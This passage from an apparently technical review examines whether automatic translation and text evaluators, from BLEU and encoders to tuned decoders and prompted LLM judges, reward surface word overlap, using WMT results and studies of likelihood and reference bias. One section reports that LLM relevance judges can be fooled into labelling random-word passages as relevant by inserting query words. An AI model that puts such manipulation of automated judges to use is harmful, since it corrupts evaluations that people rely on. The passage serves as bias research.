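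This partly supports Kasahara and Kawahara's reading. In percentage points, the largest decoder improved on the smallest model about twice as much on the pairs where BLEU was wrong as on the others. But it removed a smaller share of the smallest model's errors on those pairs, about 14% compared with 28% on the others. The larger decoders were better at judging similarity in general, but there is little sign that they had specifically learned to rely less on shared words.

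RoBERTa was right about 73% of the pairs that BLEU got wrong. The decoders gained 8 points from a 60-fold increase in size. At that rate, they would need three more such increases to catch up with RoBERTa, which would take over a quadrillion parameters. This extrapolation is too rough to take literally, but increasing size looks like an impractical way to fix this weakness.

On WMT21, accuracy barely rose as the correlation with edit distance fell. The largest decoder was right more often than the smallest when edit distance was wrong (38% against 31%) but less often when edit distance was right (83% against 86%), and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Since undivided edit distance partly measures length, the larger models may simply have penalised long translations less.

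### What else changed with size

The amount of training text grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest model had also processed about 60 times as much text as the smallest. Either the extra parameters or the extra text could have improved its handling of paraphrase.

Tuning also differed. Rank-4 LoRA trains 1% of a matrix 768 wide, as in the smallest model, but only 0.2% of one 4,096 wide. If such light tuning leaves more of a model's original behavior in place, it would have limited the larger decoders most, and the benefit of size would be greater than it appears.

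Larger models also tend to fit their training data in fewer passes, so ten epochs may have trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model more fully than the 111-million-parameter one. Bandel and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning reduces reliance on shared words, so some of the trend with size could be due to this difference in training. Fine-tuning the smallest decoder for longer would test this.

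A scaling law would be a formula that predicts the overlap correlation from the number of parameters N, such as

$$\tau(N) = c + aN^{-b}$$

The constant c is the most interesting of the three because it is the level that remains however large the model becomes. But fitting three constants to six points is risky, and each point seems to come from a single tuning run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. On SICK, all six correlations with BLEU lie within 0.014 of one another, which could easily be less than that variation. The models also share one architecture and one source of training text. A convincing estimate would need several model families, several seeds for each size, and some models that differ in size but not in training data.

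### Size and shared words in encoders

Tests of inference and paraphrase can also show whether larger models rely less on shared words. HANS consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, as in "The nurse who met the pilot slept" and "The pilot slept". A model that relies on shared words will predict that the second follows from the first. PAWS similarly tests whether a model can tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases when both sentences share most of their words.

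Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned encoders of different sizes and found that the larger ones relied less on surface overlap. If size also reduces this reliance in encoders, the trend among the Cerebras-GPT models is not evidence about one-way attention in particular.

However, even RoBERTa-large accepted about three-quarters of the high-overlap pairs that were not paraphrases. These encoders had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models with tens or hundreds of billions. The tasks also require yes-or-no style decisions, and an evaluator that gets these wrong may still score the misleading pair somewhat lower than a true paraphrase.

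### Decoders that beat encoders on translation

ReMedy is the clearest example of a tuned decoder that outperforms encoders. Tan and Monz also trained an encoder version with the same method, and the table compares decoders and encoders on the 2022 WMT data with MQM labels. The system score is the percentage of pairs of translation systems that the evaluator ranked in the same order as people did. The segment score is the equivalent for individual translations, and it also counts correctly identified ties.

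| Evaluator | Type of model | Parameters | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, single model | Encoder | 0.5B | 82.8 | 54.5 |
| ReMedy | Encoder | 0.5B | 85.8 | 55.4 |
| ReMedy | Decoder | 2B | 90.5 | 55.9 |
| ReMedy | Decoder | 9B | 91.2 | 58.9 |
| MetricX-XXL | Encoder-decoder | 13B | 85.0 | 58.8 |

The 2-billion-parameter decoder, with four times as many parameters as the encoder, was much better at ranking systems but only 0.5 points better on segments. The largest model's segment scores for English to Russian and Chinese to English may have been swapped. It has 60.4% on English to Russian, where no evaluator outside the ReMedy family exceeds 55.0%, and 55.4% on Chinese to English, slightly below the ReMedy encoder. A swap would affect a comparison with the 2023 experiment, which used Chinese to English, but not the average.

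The training recipe made a bigger difference than the type of model. The 2-billion-parameter decoder averaged 65.9% over systems and segments when trained without a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3, 72.9% with the penalty, and 73.2% with two further refinements. The encoder, trained with the full recipe, averaged 70.6%, which is higher than the decoder without the penalty but lower than the decoder with it.

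Encoders have also grown. XCOMET is an ensemble of three models with about 25 billion parameters in total. On the 2023 MQM data, the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy still beat it, by 94.1% to 92.8% at the system level and 58.2% to 57.7% at the segment level. On the 2024 MQM data, ReMedy led by 60.2% to 57.6% on segments and trailed by 0.2 points on systems. It did slightly worse than XCOMET and MetricX on the 2024 data with Error Span Annotation labels, mostly because of Hindi and Icelandic. Tan and Monz suspect that decoders have seen too little text in these languages.

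### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 task is harder to interpret because the older methods did so well. The best evaluator at the segment level was YiSi-1, which matches word vectors from an encoder and gives rarer words more weight. It scored 0.558, followed by chrF and then BERTScore, at 0.553. The version of MetricX-25 trained to always use a reference scored 0.539, the same as COMET-22, despite having over 20 times as many parameters.

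Following the reference's wording was evidently no great handicap on that data, which may be partly due to the choice of texts. Lavie and colleagues collected human ratings only for the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, to avoid paying annotators to rate near-identical translations. This choice also widened the differences in wording between candidates, which probably gave overlap formulas more differences to measure.

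At the system level, the learned evaluators had a different disadvantage because developers had tuned some of the competing translation systems to score well on COMET and similar evaluators. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769.

In 2026, large language models came out well ahead, though *Hy-MT3* reprints only ten rows of the organisers' table, not the full ranking. At the segment level, GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted and presumably a decoder, came within 0.001 of Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 0.735. Size did not help the encoders here. XCOMET-XXL, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored 0.540, well below the 0.610 of COMET-22, which has about half a billion. BERTScore, which had done so well the year before, scored 0.496. At the system level, Gemini scored 0.924, chrF 0.890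 and COMET-22 0.862.

The two years' scores are not comparable, because both the agreement measure and the labels changed. In 2026, WMT asked participants to predict scores from a contrastive form of Error Span Annotation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) explains that annotators see several translations of a text on one screen and can revise earlier scores. The instructions also describe what the scores mean. For example, 65–80% is for a translation that needs only light proofreading. Seeing the translations together should make their relative scores more consistent.

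The 2023 ranking of encoders over decoders therefore no longer holds for the best translation evaluators, but it can still hold for small models or particular datasets. Encoders kept their lead in the matched Ettin models, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* found the same with a larger decoder. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested COMETKiwi, an encoder with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations from a benchmark for reward models, which score text during training. COMETKiwi roughly matched much larger language models on German and beat them on Chinese. No study has yet compared a large encoder and a large decoder with the same size, data and tuning.

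### Overlap in the newer evaluators

None of these rankings includes an overlap correlation, but the 2025 results contain two indirect clues. The first is how much each method gains from a reference:

| Method | Systems: with reference | Systems: without | Segments: with reference | Segments: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 and COMETKiwi, about 0.5B | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25, 12B | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
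| TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |

At the system level, the gain from the reference shrinks from 0.183 for the small encoders to 0.046 for MetricX-25 and 0.013 for TASER. That would fit with models relying less on the reference's wording as they grow. At the segment level, however, TASER gains 0.050, almost as much as the small encoders and over three times as much as MetricX-25. A reference also conveys the meaning of the source, so a large gain doesn't necessarily show that a model is matching words.

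The other clue is how evaluators perform with poor references. Lavie and colleagues compared each evaluator's system-level score on five language pairs with excellent references to its score on three with mediocre ones. BLEU's score was 0.151 lower with mediocre references and BERTScore's was 0.148 lower, so matching an encoder's word vectors was no more robust than counting words. COMET-22 lost only 0.043. The reference-using version of MetricX-25 isn't among the ten largest losses, so it lost at most 0.030. GPT-4.1 lost 0.030 without seeing any references, so differences of that size may come from the languages themselves.

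Measuring the overlap correlations directly should take little effort. Lavie and colleagues put the task's data in mt-metrics-eval, a public code library, and Tan and Monz released the ReMedy models. Someone could compute Kendall's tau between each evaluator and BLEU, subtract the part that the human labels account for, and compare evaluators from half a billion to 12 billion parameters on the same translations.

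## Do prompted language-model judges show the same pattern?

It is still unclear whether prompted judges favour a reference's wording, as the decoders that Kasahara and Kawahara tuned seemed to, and few experiments have tested this directly. Prompted judges do respond to other surface features, such as repeated query words and high probability under a language model.

### How a prompted judge produces a score

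The tuned decoders of 2023 processed each text separately and then compared the two vectors. A prompted judge gets one input containing instructions, the candidate and whatever else the developer includes, such as the source, a reference or a rival candidate. It writes a score or names the better text. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested two common prompts. With GEMBA-MQM, the judge lists translation errors with their severity and gives a score based on them. With G-Eval, the judge reads a description of a criterion, such as coherence, and gives a number and an explanation.

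Some developers use the probabilities behind the written score. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, take the expected value

$$\hat{s} = \sum_k k \, P(k)$$

where P(k) is the probability that the judge would write the number k. This gives fractional scores and so produces fewer ties.

Most prompted judges still have a causal mask, but it restricts the comparison less. If the reference comes before the candidate, every candidate token can attend to the whole reference, and the token that produces the score can attend to the entire prompt. A judge can therefore check "The patient treated the doctor" against the reference word by word, which the 2023 design ruled out.

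A judge that reasons before it answers writes extra tokens after both texts, and each of these can attend to the complete input. If one-way attention limits judges' accuracy, reasoning should help, but Larionov's team found mixed results. On English-to-German translation, OpenAI's o3-mini had a correlation of 0.577 with human scores at high reasoning effort and 0.471 at low effort. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.364, while its non-reasoning counterpart reached 0.490.

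Many judges never see a reference. For them, the 2023 question can only be asked about the source text or another candidate.

### ChatGPT in the 2023 experiment

Kasahara and Kawahara also prompted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to score text pairs from 0, for completely different meanings, to 100, for identical ones. These are its Kendall's tau values with the human labels, next to those of some other methods:

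| Evaluator | WMT20 | WMT21 | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 0.113 | 0.097 | 0.669 | 0.622 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.175 | 0.136 | 0.618 | 0.656 |
| BLEU | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.244 | 0.354 |
| 6.7B decoder, tuned | 0.665 | 0.370 | 0.681 | 0.530 |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.737 | 0.658 |

ChatGPT was good at judging similarity and about as bad as BLEU at judging translations. The Japanese results showed the same split, with scores of 0.709 on similarity and 0.187 on translation when the prompt had no examples.

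Kasahara and Kawahara blamed the scale. ChatGPT's scores usually ended in 0 or 5, while most of the translation labels lay between 0.9 and 1.0, so a large share of the translations scored 95 or close to it. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found the same clustering in 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. The scores bunched at values such as 90 and 95, and few were below 60. GPT-4's scores for summaries agreed best with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, with an average tau of 0.428, compared with 0.383 on the 100-point scale and 0.339 on a 5-point one.

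Coarse scores can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the labels have no ties and a judge uses only the scores 90, 95 and 100, equally often, but never puts two translations in the wrong order. Its tau-b would still be about 0.82. If it gave 95 to nine translations out of ten and split the rest evenly between 90 and 100, its tau-b would be 0.43. Unless ChatGPT gave nearly every translation the same score, it must also have put many of them in the wrong order, possibly because the prompt asked only about meaning, whereas MQM annotators also deduct points for grammar, style and punctuation.

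The SICK result is more relevant to surface overlap because the tuned decoders' mistakes followed BLEU most closely on that dataset. ChatGPT, which is also a decoder, was practically as accurate there as RoBERTa, so a decoder can evidently do well on these sentences. But Kasahara and Kawahara did not compute an overlap correlation for ChatGPT, and we can't infer one from its accuracy. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.656 with the labels is compatible with a tau of anywhere from 0.01 to 0.70 with BLEU.

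### When the human text is a rival

An experiment on summaries might seem to show the opposite of the 2023 bias. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine decoder-only models choose between a human and a machine summary of the same article. Apart from GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public, the judges had 1 to 12 billion parameters. They included Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 models.

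The experiment worked like this:

1. From two summarisation datasets, they kept the 562 articles whose human summary was 95 to 105 words long. This was to stop length from affecting the choice.
2. Five of the models wrote summaries of about 100 words.
3. For each machine summary, they averaged four overlap scores against the human summary: BLEU with single words, BLEU with runs of up to four words, and ROUGE with single words and with pairs. (ROUGE is an overlap formula common in summarisation.)
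4. None of these averages exceeded 0.55, so they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.
5. Each judge saw the article and both summaries, and named the better summary. It then did so again with the summaries in the opposite order. If it chose the same summary both times, that counted as a preference. Otherwise it was a tie.

This produced 6,744 machine summaries and more than 94,000 judgements. The judges rarely preferred the human summary at any level of overlap. Every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, preferred the machine summary more often as its overlap with the human one fell. Mistral, for instance, preferred the machine summary less than 25% of the time when the overlap score was above 0.5. At high overlap, the judges mostly declared ties instead of preferring the machine summary, and they chose the human summary only slightly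 more often.

The prompt presented the human summary as one of two competing summaries, with no instruction to treat it as a standard. The overlap score in this experiment therefore measures how much the two summaries resemble each other, and a preference for low overlap is less remarkable than it would be if the human summary had been a reference.

A simple model shows why resemblance would produce this pattern. Let d be how much better the judge considers the machine summary than the human one, and let b be the advantage it gives to whichever summary comes first. The judge prefers the machine summary in both orders only if

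$$d > |b|$$

and the human summary only if d is below −|b|. In between, position decides and the result is a tie. As two texts become more alike, d must shrink towards zero, and for identical texts nothing is left except position. So any judge with a consistent liking for machine summaries, whatever the reason for it, will show this liking mostly when the summaries differ.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the judges may have preferred the machine summaries because machine text has a style that other models favour. The machine summaries could also have been better, which human ratings of the same pairs would help to settle. The summaries with the highest overlap also complicate the comparison, because they were rewrites of the human text instead of new summaries of the article. They would have contained the same facts as the human text, so the judges had less to choose between in content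 as well as in wording.

The closest equivalent of the 2023 bias here would be a preference for summaries that copy from the article, because that is the text the judge was supposed to compare them with. One could measure this with the same judgements by computing each summary's overlap with its article.

### Judges that see a reference

A better test would give the judge a reference and check whether its errors depend on overlap. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law exams, has most of what this test requires. It used GPT-5.4-mini to grade written solutions to legal cases. The judge received the case, an expert's reference solution and the candidate solution, in that order, and scored ten aspects for a total of 100 points.

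Human graders marked 45 of the solutions with the same scoring guide. These covered 15 cases, each with one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three graders marked each solution without knowing where it came from. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades.

Nagl's team also computed BLEU, ROUGE and other automatic measures for the solutions written by language models, and correlated them with the judge's scores. That correlation can't show bias by itself, because a good solution will probably share many legal terms with the expert's. A more useful test would subtract the human grade from the judge's and correlate the difference with overlap. If the judge rewarded the expert's wording more than people do, this correlation should be positive.

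This test has a weakness too, since the result also depends on how widely each set of scores is spread. With J for the judge's score, H for the human grade and O for overlap, the covariance is

$$\text{cov}(J-H,\ O) = \sigma_O\,(r_{JO}\,\sigma_J - r_{HO}\,\sigma_H)$$

where σ is a standard deviation and r a correlation. Suppose that both sets of scores have the same positive correlation with overlap, but the judge's are less spread out because it avoids very high and very low scores. Then the first term is smaller than the second and the result is negative, which could hide a real bias in another judge of this kind. A partial overlap correlation avoids the problem, because it does not depend on the spread of the scores.

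*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests how much judges rely on a reference answer by replacing it. The judges decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct, so a new reference should change which answers they accept. When the new reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training, the judge tended to ignore it. When the new reference agreed with what the judge had learned, accuracy was almost the same as with the original. A judge that merely matched words would follow any reference equally well, so these judges relied too little on references that contradicted their training.

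Judges may behave differently on translation, where they are less strongly inclined toward one answer. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that language-model evaluators relied too much on the reference and made little use of the source. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores were fairly stable under most changes to the prompt, but less so when the prompt included a reference answer marked as deserving full marks. It also found that some such changes improved the judges' results. A reference can shift scores by showing what a good answer contains, so a shift alone is not evidence of word matching.

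One could test whether a judge compares meaning or matches wording by giving it the same candidate with two references that mean the same thing but share different amounts of wording with the candidate. A judge that compares meaning should give the candidate the same score with either reference. ACES instead keeps the reference fixed and varies the good translation.

### Evaluators with flawed references

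*REBEAL* changes the reference while keeping the candidate the same, but only to make the reference worse. A decline in the relative quality of human references prompted the work. The reference ranked first among all translations in five of six language pairs at WMT in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across the three years, annotators marked errors in between 19% and 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. An evaluator that rewards similarity to a flawed reference may penalise a translation that improves on it.

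Kim and colleagues took 705 English segments with human-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and corrupted each translation in seven ways. They then scored the same candidates against the clean and corrupted references. The table gives the percentage of segments for which the corrupted reference led to a higher score:

| Change to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
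|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Parts of the source copied in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation in a third language instead | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring segment instead | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Names swapped | 98 | 95 | 27 | 23 |

The two newer learned evaluators look more robust when averaged over all seven rows, at 7% to 8% against 15% for chrF and BERTScore. That advantage depends entirely on the last row. Without it, the two newer evaluators average 4% to 5%, while chrF and BERTScore average about 1%.

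The last row is also the least trustworthy. Swapping names raised chrF by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. Putting wrong names into a reference can't make it that much more similar to a candidate, so something besides the names must have changed. In one published example, the source is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", which contains no name, and the altered German reference rewords the entire sentence. Two of Kim and colleagues' conclusions therefore need checking against the data: that no metric detects swapped names, and that this changes the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems.

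The typos are more informative about surface overlap. Typos in the reference don't affect the candidate's quality, so the scores of an evaluator that compared meanings should hardly change. Scores from XCOMET-XXL, a bidirectional encoder, fell by 0.21 on average when typos affected 30% of the reference and by 0.47 when they affected 90%. For comparison, it scored good translations at about 0.96 in a related test in the same paper. XCOMET also had the source, which it could have used to detect that the candidates were as good as before. The percentages in the table miss this problem because they count only score increases, so an evaluator that relied entirely on matching the reference's spelling would do very well.

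Naturally occurring errors seem to do less harm. Kim and colleagues scored 288 error-free human translations into German against a second human translation, which contained errors in 215 cases. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 with a clean reference and 0.910 with a flawed one. But the score from COMETKiwi-XXL, which doesn't use references, dropped even more on the same segments, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with flawed references were probably harder to judge.

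*REBEAL* includes no prompted judges. In its closest test, the language model Qwen3.5-27B translated each source with either a clean or a corrupted reference in its prompt. For six of the seven corruptions, the output moved away from the clean reference by 23 to 25 points on an edit-distance scale. The model probably copied most of the clean reference when it had one and wrote its own translation when it didn't. Kim and colleagues infer instead that the model follows the corruption, but then such different corruptions would be unlikely to produce such similar shifts. Copying the clean reference would still show reliance on its wording, since the model was instructed to treat the source as the main guide.

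### Non-literal translation

Slang, idioms and poetry are good test cases for overlap bias because a good translation often shares little wording with any particular reference. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test set from social media posts, culture-specific expressions, poetry and literature, covering both directions between Chinese and English. Ten systems translated each text, and at least two annotators with translation degrees scored each translation on a five-point scale. The set has 7,530 scores.

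The combined score in the table averages 12 measures of agreement with people, six for whole systems and six for single segments. The last two columns give the correlation for single segments.

| Evaluator | Reference? | Combined | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 64.9 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| COMET | Yes | 69.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| XCOMET | Yes | 54.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
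| MetricX-24 | Yes | 56.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 42.8 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GEMBA-MQM, prompted | No | 68.7 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GEMBA-DA, prompted | No | 77.2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| RATE, prompted, with web search | No | 80.4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The best prompted judges, which used no reference, clearly beat every tuned evaluator at judging single segments. The prompt also mattered. GEMBA-DA, which asks for an overall score, did much better than GEMBA-MQM, and another prompted method, EAPrompt, reached only 47.4.

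COMETKiwi, like the judges, had no reference to match words against, yet it did worst of all the evaluators in the table, so the absence of word matching doesn't by itself explain the judges' lead. Tian and colleagues argue that encoders like COMETKiwi's learned mostly from literal or formal text and can't interpret expressions of this kind. Gaps in knowledge also limit prompted judges. RATE, Tian's own method, can look up unfamiliar slang and allusions and compare a translation with ones it has already scored. Without the search step, its combined score fell from 80.4 to 77.6.

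BLEU's high position is odd for a test of non-literal translation. It beat XCOMET and MetricX-24 mainly by ranking whole systems well, especially for translation into Chinese, where its rank correlation was 0.92 and XCOMET's was 0.41. The references may partly explain this. For everything except part of the poetry, annotators chose the best of five translations by Gemini 3 Pro, and they edited only 29% of the references. Strong language models probably share more phrasing with Gemini than weak translation systems do. If so, overlap with the reference would favor the better systems for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

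The judges' advantage may not extend to ordinary text. On English-to-German data from WMT 2023, RATE had a segment-level correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for MetricX-23.

### Query words in relevance judgements

Search engineers also use prompted judges to decide whether a passage answers a query. A judge could still rely on words shared by the passage and the query instead of their meaning, even though the query is not a reference. Researchers have tested for this bias directly in search.

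*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that, in cases where language-model judges and people disagreed, the judges seemed to be influenced by query words. To test this, the researchers made 100-word passages of random words and inserted each word of a query at a random position. Judges including GPT-4 could be led to rate these passages as relevant, even though random words don't answer a query. Most of the judges were also considerably more likely than people to rate ordinary passages as relevant.

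Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated words from meaning more carefully. They took passages that both people and the judge had labelled irrelevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- **Meaning only:** a sentence that answers the query without its words, about how "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size".
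- **Words only:** a sentence that mentions the terms "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping.
- **The query itself.**

Only the first version makes the passage relevant, so if the other two also raise the label, the judge is responding to wording rather than relevance. Yu and colleagues conclude that relevance judgements can be highly sensitive to such surface cues and to passage length. Summarising a passage lowered its label for all four judges, even when the meaning stayed the same.

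The judges were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and generally rated passages higher than people did. On a four-point scale, they rated 45% to 67% of passages higher and only 5% to 12% lower. When choosing between two passages of different quality, they changed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases after the order was swapped. In the remaining cases, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. Larger judges may be less affected by query words, although the 2025 result for GPT-4 shows that size alone did not prevent the problem.

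These results are the clearest evidence that prompted judges can reward shared words. They do not show that one-way attention is the cause, since neither experiment included an encoder. The inserted words also do not form the long matching sequences that BLEU rewards most.

### Likelihood bias

A judge can also favour text that a language model finds probable, whether or not that text resembles a reference. Ohi and colleagues call this likelihood bias. For an output $t_o$ written in response to an input $t_i$ and a task description d, they calculate the log-probability and the judge's error:

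$$LS = \log P(t_o \mid t_i, d), \qquad US = \text{Score}_{\text{judge}} - \text{Score}_{\text{human}}$$

after rescaling both sets of scores to the same mean and range. The bias is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho(LS,\ US)$$

A value of 1 means that the judge overrates probable text as consistently as possible, and 0 means that it has no such tendency. The same formula would measure overlap bias if BLEU replaced the log-probability.

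GPT-3.5 had a BiasScore of 0.38 when judging sentences written from structured data and 0.43 when judging grammar corrections, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. Ohi's team could not get GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they used Llama's for both models. On the structured-data task, GPT-3.5 was more biased when judging relevance (0.43) than fluency (0.26). Probable sentences are usually fluent, so a preference for them distorts fluency scores less.

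Ohi and colleagues reduced the bias by putting eight of the most biased cases into the prompt, along with their human scores. On structured data, GPT-3.5's BiasScore fell to 0.32, and the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

Stureborg and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4, which gave higher ratings to summaries with lower perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a higher probability. As GPT-4's coherence ratings rose from 2 to 5, the summaries' average perplexity fell from 8.15 to 5.34. For ratings by human experts, it fell only from 6.80 to 6.36.

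A smooth paraphrase may be probable under a language model even if it shares almost no words with the reference, and an exact copy of an oddly worded reference may be improbable. Likelihood and overlap are harder to separate when the reference is in the prompt, because language models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared. A judge that favours probable text could then favour the reference's wording as a side effect.

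Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, tried to reduce likelihood bias in a different type of evaluator, which uses the probability of the candidate as its score and never writes a judgement. They combine a larger model with a smaller one from the same family:

$$\text{ContrastScore} = \sum_t \log \big| p^{\,t}_{\text{large}} - 0.1\, p^{\,t}_{\text{small}} \big|$$

where each p is the probability that a model gives to token t of the candidate. These are the BiasScores:

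| Evaluator | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.348 | 0.212 |
| Llama 3B | 0.385 | 0.245 |
| Llama 8B | 0.381 | 0.352 |
| ContrastScore, Llama 8B and 3B | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.398 | 0.463 |
| ContrastScore, Qwen 7B and 3B | 0.329 | 0.287 |

For Llama, the method lowered the BiasScore by 37% on summaries and 61% on translations. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.457 to 0.498 on summaries and from 0.566 to 0.572 on translations evaluated without references.

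The figures for single models exaggerate the problem, because the score of a single model is its log-probability, which therefore appears on both sides of the BiasScore. If such scores have a correlation of r with human scores and the same spread, the correlation between probability and error is

$$\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{2-2r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

For Llama 8B, this gives about 0.52 on summaries and 0.47 on translations, higher than Wang and colleagues measured. Any evaluator of this type that disagrees with people at all will appear to have likelihood bias. The measure is more meaningful for a prompted judge, whose written score is separate from the text's probability.
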